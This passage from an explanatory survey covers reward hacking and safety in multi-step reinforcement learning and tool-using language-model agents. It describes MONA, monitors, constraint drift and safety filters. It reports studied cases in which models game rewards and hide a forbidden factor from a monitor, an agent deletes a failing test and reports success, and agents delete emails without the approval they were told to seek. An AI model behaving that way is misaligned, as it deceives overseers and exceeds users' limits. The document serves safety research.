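| 0.95 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.98 | 1.83 | 4.09 |

At γ = 0.99, the first robot blocks the camera. Shortening the horizon to γ = 0.9 prevents this, because the intended plan then scores slightly higher. But it also leads the second robot to let the joint fail, because the future failure then counts for only 0.61 points, less than the cost of the oil.

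Blocking the camera is worthwhile for the first robot when γ is above about 0.903, and oiling the joint is worthwhile for the second only when γ is above about 0.923. No single value of γ gives the right result in both cases, and between those two values the first robot wrongly blocks the camera and the second wrongly leaves the joint unoiled.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of precautions being lost when an agent plans less far ahead. On one simulated task, an agent that planned five steps ahead earned much more reward than one that planned a single step, and its safety filter intervened less often. Planning nine steps ahead brought no lasting improvement over five. The one-step planner did badly even though its objective included an estimate of long-term value.

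Developers also shorten horizons for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show that for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor γ is equivalent to adding a penalty that discourages fitting noise in the data. According to *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon for planning with a learned model grows as the learner collects more data. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm failed on one task once γ exceeded 0.99, although the task had a finite length.

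A system may therefore have a short horizon for reasons unrelated to safety. When its developers collect more data, they have a good reason to raise γ, and raising it could bring back plans that the old value happened to exclude.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a short horizon with foresight from an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action with

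r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

and with nothing that happens afterwards. Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. The overseer can be a person or a model trained on people's judgments.

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates those prospects from what later happens. In MONA the overseer supplies the estimate without observing the consequences of the action.

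Suppose every move of the box-pushing robot costs 0.01 points, and there is no discounting. Blocking the camera earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88 points and the intended plan earns 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, so ordinary training favors blocking. Under MONA, the overseer forecasts the result of pushing in one box from wherever the robot now stands:

- A first move toward the hole leaves two moves to go, so it scores −0.01 + 0.98 = 0.97.
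- A first move toward the camera leaves four, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95.

The robot heads for the hole. The overseer doesn't need to know about the camera trick, because the points from the second box never count towards the score of the first move.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step* hacks, which need at least two steps to earn the reward. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, and MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take one step.

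If the overseer's forecasts equal the values of the best policy, MONA produces the best policy. If they equal the values of following an expert from the next step on, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but how far ahead the policy accounts for consequences depends on the overseer.

### Writing tests and judging loans

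Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, in episodes of two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the first experiment, Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

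After about 500 training steps, the model trained with the ordinary method wrote tests that were correct but useless. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

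In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

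MONA reached roughly that score. The ordinarily trained model scored well above it, although the monitor almost never found a mention of nationality. That model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and MONA's did not. MONA gave up a lot of measured reward, since a perfect score was 1, but all of the lost reward depended on using nationality.

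In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary training still led the model to hide it. They suspect the original model already tended not to mention nationality, so it seldom did so during training and seldom received the reward. Removing the monitor's penalty might therefore not make such a model more open.

### Blocking the camera

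The box-pushing example comes from the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, which uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a limit of 50 steps. Because the setup is small, Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon from one step to the whole run.

A fixed cutoff of M steps is stricter than discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 1.2 percent of its size, so it would be worth giving up one point now for a reward of 100 then. With a cutoff, a reward beyond step M contributes nothing directly to the score, however large it is.

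With perfect forecasts, a one-step horizon was enough to learn the task, while long horizons led to camera blocking. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In versions of the game where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe as well. But a designer who doesn't know what hacks exist also doesn't know how many steps they take, so has to choose a cautious horizon.

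A shorter horizon doesn't always hurt performance, either. In another example from the same paper, one path is ahead after one step, behind after two and ahead again after three. A planner that looks one step ahead takes that path and earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and loses 91. Similarly, a short horizon can't guarantee that an agent never starts a long hack, because the first steps might look good on their own.

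Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original experiment's published data to confirm the contrast between the methods, both of which had used a neural network. He then replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. One model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. He used the difference between the two estimates as approval.

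| Training | Intended behavior | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned forecasts, best run | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from the original data, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row comes from a run of only 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million. Heath attributes the low success rate to this short training. The absence of hacking is weak evidence, because an agent that rarely manages to push in one box is unlikely to have learned a longer plan for pushing in two.

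### Forecasts that bring the hack back

Replacing the overseer's forecast with a simulation of what happens next can remove the protection that a one-step horizon provides. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy decide on the loan, and using the reward for that decision as approval. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy decided by nationality without detecting the slant. The horizon was still one step, but the approval now depended on the outcome of the second step.

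More accurate forecasters can cause the same problem without any simulation. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast how well each summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. In MONA, approval has to reflect whether the plan seems good to someone who understands it, and a forecast based on reasons the overseer can't follow doesn't meet that condition.

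This restriction also excludes good plans that nobody understands. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move a low score, so MONA would have had trouble learning it. Excluding such moves has no benefit in Go, because the reward for winning is exactly right. Where the reward may be wrong, a surprising move that earns a high reward could equally be exploiting an error in it.

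Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacks by the systems of 2025, so they didn't recommend MONA for those systems. They also advised making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. If a single step consists of writing an entire program, a plan that would otherwise have taken many steps could fit inside it, and MONA would offer no protection.

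### Slow levels that adjust fast ones

Forecasts are less useful when nobody can predict the long-term effect, such as whether a list of videos will bring someone back next week. The multi-scale bandits of Rastogi and colleagues learn from actual return visits, but use them only to choose among a few policies trained on clicks. A designer can create those policies by training one and then altering it, for instance by moving certain items up the ranking, or by training several policies, each with different weights on several kinds of immediate feedback.

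They tested the second approach on five-turn conversations between a chatbot and simulated users, who were either children or experts. The fast level produced each answer. The slow level chose whether to put more weight on helpfulness or harmlessness for each type of user, and learned from another model's rating of the whole conversation. This earned higher ratings than using the same weights for every user. Optimizing single turns produced answers that were acceptable individually but made the whole conversation worse.

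A direct comparison between the two-level method and ordinary, or "flat", reinforcement learning used a problem small enough for Q-learning to solve. A recommender picks two, four or six items out of ten, does this five times, and receives one reward at the end. With four items, there are 210 possible sets at every step. In the two-level version, the fast level picks the most relevant items, and the slow level chooses one of eight adjustments to the relevance scores. Q-learning needed 10 to 62 times as many episodes as the two-level version to reach the same reward.

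That advantage depends on the eight adjustments including a good one, and the researchers made sure they did. The count also leaves out any data needed to train the fast level. In their 50-parameter example, the saving in data falls from 98 to 88 percent if ten fast observations count as much as one slow one. They acknowledge that a more advanced form of reinforcement learning would have been a stronger competitor.

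This restricts planning differently from MONA. The slow level does respond to real outcomes, so it could learn to choose a fast policy that raises weekly returns in a way nobody intended. But it can't invent such a policy, and with only eight options, people can examine each one before the system uses it.

### When one-step training produces long-term behavior

Setting the discount factor γ to zero removes later rewards from the policy's update, but those rewards can still influence which policy survives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a repeated game in which a program in effect plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point.

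| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting is always better for the current step, so a myopic program should defect every time and average −0.5, while a program that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behavior in this test because it represents any action that changes later inputs for the program's benefit, such as making users easier to predict.

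A simple policy-gradient method with γ = 0 learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly changing the new copies' settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate.

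The outer loop compares rewards on the last step of each interval. A program that has been cooperating steadily gets 0 on that step, and one that has been defecting gets −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator without any change to the rewards or the discount factor.

Any selection by results can have this effect. A company that trains several myopic recommenders and keeps the one with the most returning users after a month is running an outer loop by hand. Developers who train several models with MONA and release the one with the best final outcomes would again be selecting for multi-step strategies. This selection would be much weaker than in training, because they would have only a few models to choose from.

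Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with γ = 0 failed the test in three runs out of five, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the program usually repeats its last action. Its estimate for cooperating therefore comes largely from steps that follow cooperation, where the reward is 0, and its estimate for defecting comes largely from steps that follow defection, where the reward is −0.5. The estimates reflect the delayed benefit of cooperating because successive actions are correlated.

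The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a cooperator and a defector keep trading places, the cooperator always arrives where the last action was to defect and gets −1, while the defector arrives where the last action was to cooperate and gets 0.5. Cooperating then benefits a competitor, so the outer loop favors the defector.

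In the repeated game, swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, in which showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. The outer loop made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. Only recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy showed this extra drift, so a test on a weak model could have missed it. Swapping would be harder still on a real platform, because it relies on the copies of the environment not influencing one another, and groups of users who share articles do influence one another.

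## Language-model agents that act over many steps

A language model that only answers questions works much like the news page, because a reply has no effect on the next person's prompt. An *agent* built on the same model can also open files, send messages and run programs, so each step changes the situation at the next.

### One reply or a run with tools

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025), a survey of more than 500 works, describes training on people's preferences between single replies, as in RLHF, as a Markov decision process (MDP) with a horizon of one step. It describes training an agent to use tools as a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent receives an observation o = O(s) instead of the full state s. For example, an agent repairing a program sees only the files it has opened.

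| | Preferences over single replies | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | One prompt | The situation at each step, only partly observed |
| Actions | Text | Text and tool calls |
| What happens next | The episode ends | A new state, which depends on the action and on chance |
| Reward | One score for the reply, r(a) | A reward for finishing the task, sometimes also for progress along the way |
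| Objective | E[r(a)] | E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] |
| Where to check a rule | On the finished reply | Before each tool call, taking earlier calls into account |

The last row is not in the survey, but it follows from the other rows. A developer can check a finished reply before anyone reads it and discard it without causing harm. But by the time an agent gives its final answer, it may already have sent data or deleted a file.

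The survey's model is too simple when somebody acts on the agent's text, because it assumes that only tool calls affect the outside world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) also studies an assistant that advises a driver, where the physical effect of the advice is whatever the driver does in response.

The credit-assignment methods described earlier treated each token as an action. For agents, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, treat a whole round as one step, with a complete message or tool call as the action. The software around the model then builds the next observation from the record of all rounds so far:

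oₜ₊₁ = C(z₀, z₁, …, zₜ)

Here zₜ is the record of round t, and C is the rule for constructing the model's next input. C may keep the whole history, select parts of it or replace it with a summary. Such a rule is necessary because tool outputs can be very long. But the model's input at round 50 may omit a user's instruction from round 0 that still applies.

### Harmless steps that cause harm together

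Suppose an office agent is allowed to read customer records and to email an outside supplier. Each permission is reasonable on its own. If the agent reads the records and then copies them into an email to the supplier, it has leaked them using only permitted tools.

A designer could add one bit to the state, recording whether the agent has read customer data, and block outside email once it has. That works, but the designer has to think of every dangerous combination in advance.

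Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *TRACE*, instead train a classifier to judge the whole run. They point out that evidence of harm may be sparse, may appear long before its consequences, or may be meaningful only in combination with other evidence. In one of their examples, no single passage is unsafe, but together the passages amount to misleading advertising that exaggerates a product's benefits.

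TRACE uses two copies of a language model. The first reads the whole run followed by 16 trainable vectors, and its activations at those 16 positions serve as a summary. The second reads the whole run and this summary, then outputs the probability that the run was unsafe. Training requires only one label per run, safe or unsafe.

Hong and colleagues tested TRACE with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of runs that each method classified correctly using Qwen3-8B.

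| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| AgentAuditor, which consults safety guidelines | 80.8 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| MAGE, which updates a written memory at each step | 83.1 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| TRACE | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.4 |

TRACE's largest gain over the strongest competitor, 12.6 percentage points, came with a model other than Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-8B, TRACE led by only about one point on the last two benchmarks, less than MAGE's variation between training runs. TRACE also missed about one in eight unsafe runs on ASSEBench.

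TRACE's advantage was clearer on long inputs. On another benchmark, LongSafety, researchers can lengthen the context step by step. At more than 8,000 words, the safety rate had fallen from 78 to 55 percent with MAGE but only from 79 to 76 percent with TRACE. Hong and colleagues say this is because MAGE has to select what to store before it is clear what will matter, while TRACE compresses the run after it has ended. Because TRACE works on finished runs, it can identify a harmful run but can't stop one in progress, a problem they leave to future work.

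### Rules that lose their force

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term *constraint drift* for what happens when a safety rule stops governing an agent's actions partway through a run. Their examples involve coding agents:

- A summary turns "do not delete outside auth" into "clean up irrelevant files".
- One agent delegates a read-only inspection, and the next agent edits the files.
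- A secret key ends up in a message between two agents.
- The log records a deletion but not who authorized it.
- An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success.

This is a position paper, and its categories are conceptual and overlap. In its one empirical study, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and business to compare a filter on the final answer with one on every recorded channel. The table shows the percentage of runs that leaked sensitive information in each place.

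| Filter | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Final answer only | 2.9 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Every channel | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

A developer who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the first filter had nearly solved the problem. The replay can't show how the agents would have behaved if a filter had removed information they expected, because the runs were already over. The strictest version of the filter leaked nothing but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A version that distinguished between permitted and forbidden items kept all the permitted information and leaked forbidden information in 1.7 percent of cases.

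Li and colleagues propose storing each important rule outside the conversation, as a signed record with a scope, version and expiry date, and checking every critical action against the current records. They prove that no critical action can then bypass the rules, assuming the checker handles every such action and correctly identifies its effects. The second assumption is hard to meet. They also concede that instructions such as "be careful with this data" may never become precise rules, and would leave some of these to human review.

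### What summaries leave out

An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its model can take as input. The usual solution is *compaction*, in which the software asks a model to summarize the work so far and then continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models that accept a million tokens performed tasks about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000.

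Compaction, which summarizes an agent's earlier context to save space, loses rules much more readily than other information. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced ConPACT, a benchmark that tests whether a user's constraints survive compaction, and warns that an agent that loses them may take actions the user has explicitly forbidden. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept an average of only 17 percent of the constraints on this benchmark. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them.

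These findings are compatible because a summary can contain everything an agent needs to finish cleaning an inbox and still leave out the instruction to ask before deleting. A test that measures only whether the agent finishes won't detect that the instruction is missing.

Removing old text also helps, because it kept models from repeating their own mistakes in the running-total experiment described earlier. A designer who pins the rules separately can remove the rest of the history without losing the rules.

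Long-term memory can lose restrictions too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on using it. Storing a label with each memory to record its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

### When the rule is still in the input

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that remain in a long text but lose influence over the model. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) demonstrates the second failure. In its main example, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue with the inbox, and it starts deleting emails without approval.

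The SCARBench benchmark contains 103 scenarios involving email, finance, files, calendars, devices, network requests and scripts. Each scenario has four versions, because the history can be short or long and the user may or may not repeat the rule when returning to the task. The rule remains in force throughout, and nobody tries to trick the agent. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model finished the task but broke the rule.

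| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

Most of the models committed many violations only when the history was long and the rule was not repeated. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, so the rule was still in the model's input.

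Shen and colleagues use the name GHOST for a matched pair of long runs in which the model finishes safely when the user repeats the rule and unsafely when the user doesn't. This happened in 11.5 percent of pairs for GPT-5.5 (95 percent confidence interval, 6.4 to 17.1 percent). Rates for the other models ranged from 6.8 to 27.8 percent.

Some models may have treated the old rule as applying only to the original request. In the short histories, however, most of them followed the rule almost every time, even though it was not repeated.

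The models seem to have more trouble finding the relevant rule than obeying it. A general reminder reduced Qwen3.5-4B's violation rate only from 31.1 to 28.0 percent. A keyword search that retrieved three old messages reduced it to 16.5 percent, and a method given the correct rule and a checker for it reduced it to 0.4 percent.

STAR-Guard, the researchers' own defense, uses a language model to extract each rule when the user states it, rather than being given the correct rule in advance. It stores the rule with its scope and the actions that trigger it. When a matching task comes up, STAR-Guard adds the rule to the agent's input and checks each proposed action before it runs. This reduced violations from 31.1 to 1.9 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and from 12.4 percent to zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also safely finished 94.0 percent of tasks, up from 76.3 percent, so the defense wasn't simply blocking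 every action.

Finding no violations in only 103 different scenarios is compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 3 percent. The same team designed the benchmark and the defense, so an independent test would be valuable. STAR-Guard fails if the language model doesn't extract the rule correctly.

Even a small remaining risk accumulates, as the earlier calculation of the chance of an error-free run showed for independent steps. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound that doesn't require independence. If an agent has n opportunities to break a rule, and each carries a risk of at least ε whatever happened before, the chance of a violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here n counts occasions such as a possible deletion, not turns of conversation. A violation is not inevitable if the risk falls quickly enough. For example, if the risk starts at 10 percent and halves at each opportunity, the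 total chance of a violation can never exceed 20 percent.

### Actions with lasting effects

A user can ignore a bad reply but may not be able to recover a payment or a deleted database. Shen and colleagues therefore count a run as unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage. They cite news reports of agents deleting email without permission, damaging databases and removing files. In one report, from February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta said an agent had run amok in her inbox.

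OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed and paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests based on those failures, improved the model's training for long tasks, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control.

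According to OpenAI, the persistence that makes these models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behavior, so developers also need to monitor models closely and be able to intervene, pause a model or return to an earlier version.

### Optimization within a single run

An agent can also become more harmful during a run without further training. Suppose it keeps rewriting a tweet to get more engagement, using the results of each version to write the next. The tweets may become more toxic because toxicity attracts attention. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*.

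Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, try to prevent it without retraining the model. LCO, short for "LLM-based constraint optimization", works as follows:

1. Before starting, the model writes three to five safety rules for the particular task, such as not deleting protected files.
2. It generates several candidate outputs or actions.
3. It combines the best candidates and rewrites the worst, in imitation of a genetic algorithm.
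4. Another model, GPT-4o, ranks the candidates for safety and usefulness. If they all break the rules, the run stops.

Wan and colleagues tested this on tweet writing and on ToolEmu, a simulated environment for tool-use tasks. They compared it with the unmodified models, with *Self-Defense*, which adapts a defense against malicious prompts, and with *Goal Priority*, a prompt that puts safety before the task. The table gives the percentage of tweet-writing runs in which toxicity rose and the percentage of tool-use runs with unsafe behavior.

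| Model | Tweets, unmodified | Tweets, Goal Priority | Tweets, LCO | Tools, unmodified | Tools, Goal Priority | Tools, LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 31.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 | 21.5 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0 | 70.0 | 52.6 | 33.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |

For GPT-4, the reductions are 39 and 15 percentage points. But the simple prompt did better than LCO on tweets for two of the four models. The paper also reports GPT-4's unsafe rate with LCO on the tool tasks inconsistently, as 6.99 percent in the main results and 0.69 percent in the comparison of LCO's components. Either figure is a large improvement over the unmodified model, but these are old models, and the results may not apply to current ones.

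LCO also takes more computation. With three candidates per step, the average task used 4,890 tokens instead of 1,030, and the average delay rose from 2.6 to 9.3 seconds.

Despite its name, LCO's stated objective at each step is r(a, s) − e(a, s), the action's contribution to the task minus its side effects. This is the penalized reward of the Lagrangian method with the multiplier fixed at 1. Only the stopping rule enforces a limit, and neither the objective nor the stopping rule calculates whether a permitted action will make a later violation unavoidable.

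### Safety filters for language models

Safety filters from control theory do make that calculation, but they need a model of each action's consequences. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) notes that using a language model for control means losing the formal guarantees of classical predictive control.

A filter can still give a guarantee if it models the machine that carries out the commands. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) places a filter between a language model and a small wheeled robot. The filter uses data on the robot's motion to predict where it could go over several steps. The paper claims that this guarantees collision avoidance, which is plausible because the filter doesn't have to predict the language model's output.

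Other researchers apply control barrier functions to text generation. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats the model's internal activations as the state and uses learned safety classifiers to define the limits. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep the text a minimum distance from the boundary that a toxicity classifier draws. They prove that this margin holds under certain conditions and demonstrate it on a small transformer.

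The mathematics carries over well, but the guarantee applies only to the classifier's score, so the filter lets a harmful text through if the classifier rates it as safe. These filters also control only what the model writes, not what happens when a tool carries out a command.

Pandya and colleagues define failure by its effect on the world. As in reachability analysis, a state's value V is the smallest distance from failure the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on, and the state is safe if V is at least zero. Suppose a shopping assistant must keep a bank balance of at least $800. The balance is $1,200, there is no further income, and the assistant signs a binding contract for twelve monthly payments of $50. The first payment leaves $1,150, but the ninth will take the balance below the limit. The state is unrecoverable as soon as the assistant signs, so the filter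 has to block the signature.

Nobody can list every state of a conversation, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate V from the history. They report that in simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance, this method detected danger more accurately than filters trained on labeled text, without reducing task performance. But a learned estimate can be wrong, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

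The same training produces a fallback policy for dangerous situations. Most filters for language models only refuse, which is not enough when a car is heading for an obstacle and someone needs to brake or steer.

### A guarantee from logs

In the preprint *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) try to recover a formal guarantee for agents with tools. An engineer describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The method estimates from logs how each type of tool call changes these facts. It then works backward from the last step, assuming the worst transition probabilities that the logs don't rule out and the worst choices that the filter permits the agent to make.

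The result is an upper limit on the chance of irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps, at a chosen level of confidence. The limit holds for any language model used with the filter, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the calculation. It depends on five assumptions, which are more realistic for some agents than others.

| Assumption | How well it fits agents |
|---|---|
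| The listed facts contain everything that affects the next state | Hard to ensure, because earlier messages may matter in ways nobody listed |
| Harm is permanent | Fits a wired payment or a deleted database |
| Stopping is always possible and safe | Fits work on files, but not a moving car |
| Tools respond the same way to every model | Fits a file system, but not a service that adapts to whoever is using it |
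| Engineers know every possible outcome of each call | Hard to ensure for unfamiliar tools, and one missing outcome breaks the guarantee |

In tests with seven controllers, six of them based on language models, Baheri and Wei's filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. In one test where the logs contained no example of a particular hazard, a simpler method that relied on the estimated probabilities certified the system as safe and then failed, while the filter remained safe.

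This caution requires a lot of data. Suppose the filter covers 100 combinations of state and action, the required confidence is 95 percent, and each call either causes harm or doesn't. After 1,000 harmless uses of one combination, their formula still allows a risk of 6.4 percent per use. Reducing this to 1 percent takes about 41,000 uses. (Bounds designed for rare events can be much tighter.)

Baheri and Wei also calculate how much the limit on risk rises if the listed facts leave something out. For two histories with the same listed facts, they add up the absolute differences in the probability of each possible next state. If η is the largest value this sum can take, the limit rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. With η = 0.001, the increase is up to 0.05 percentage points for one step, 5 points for 100 steps and 50 points for 1,000.
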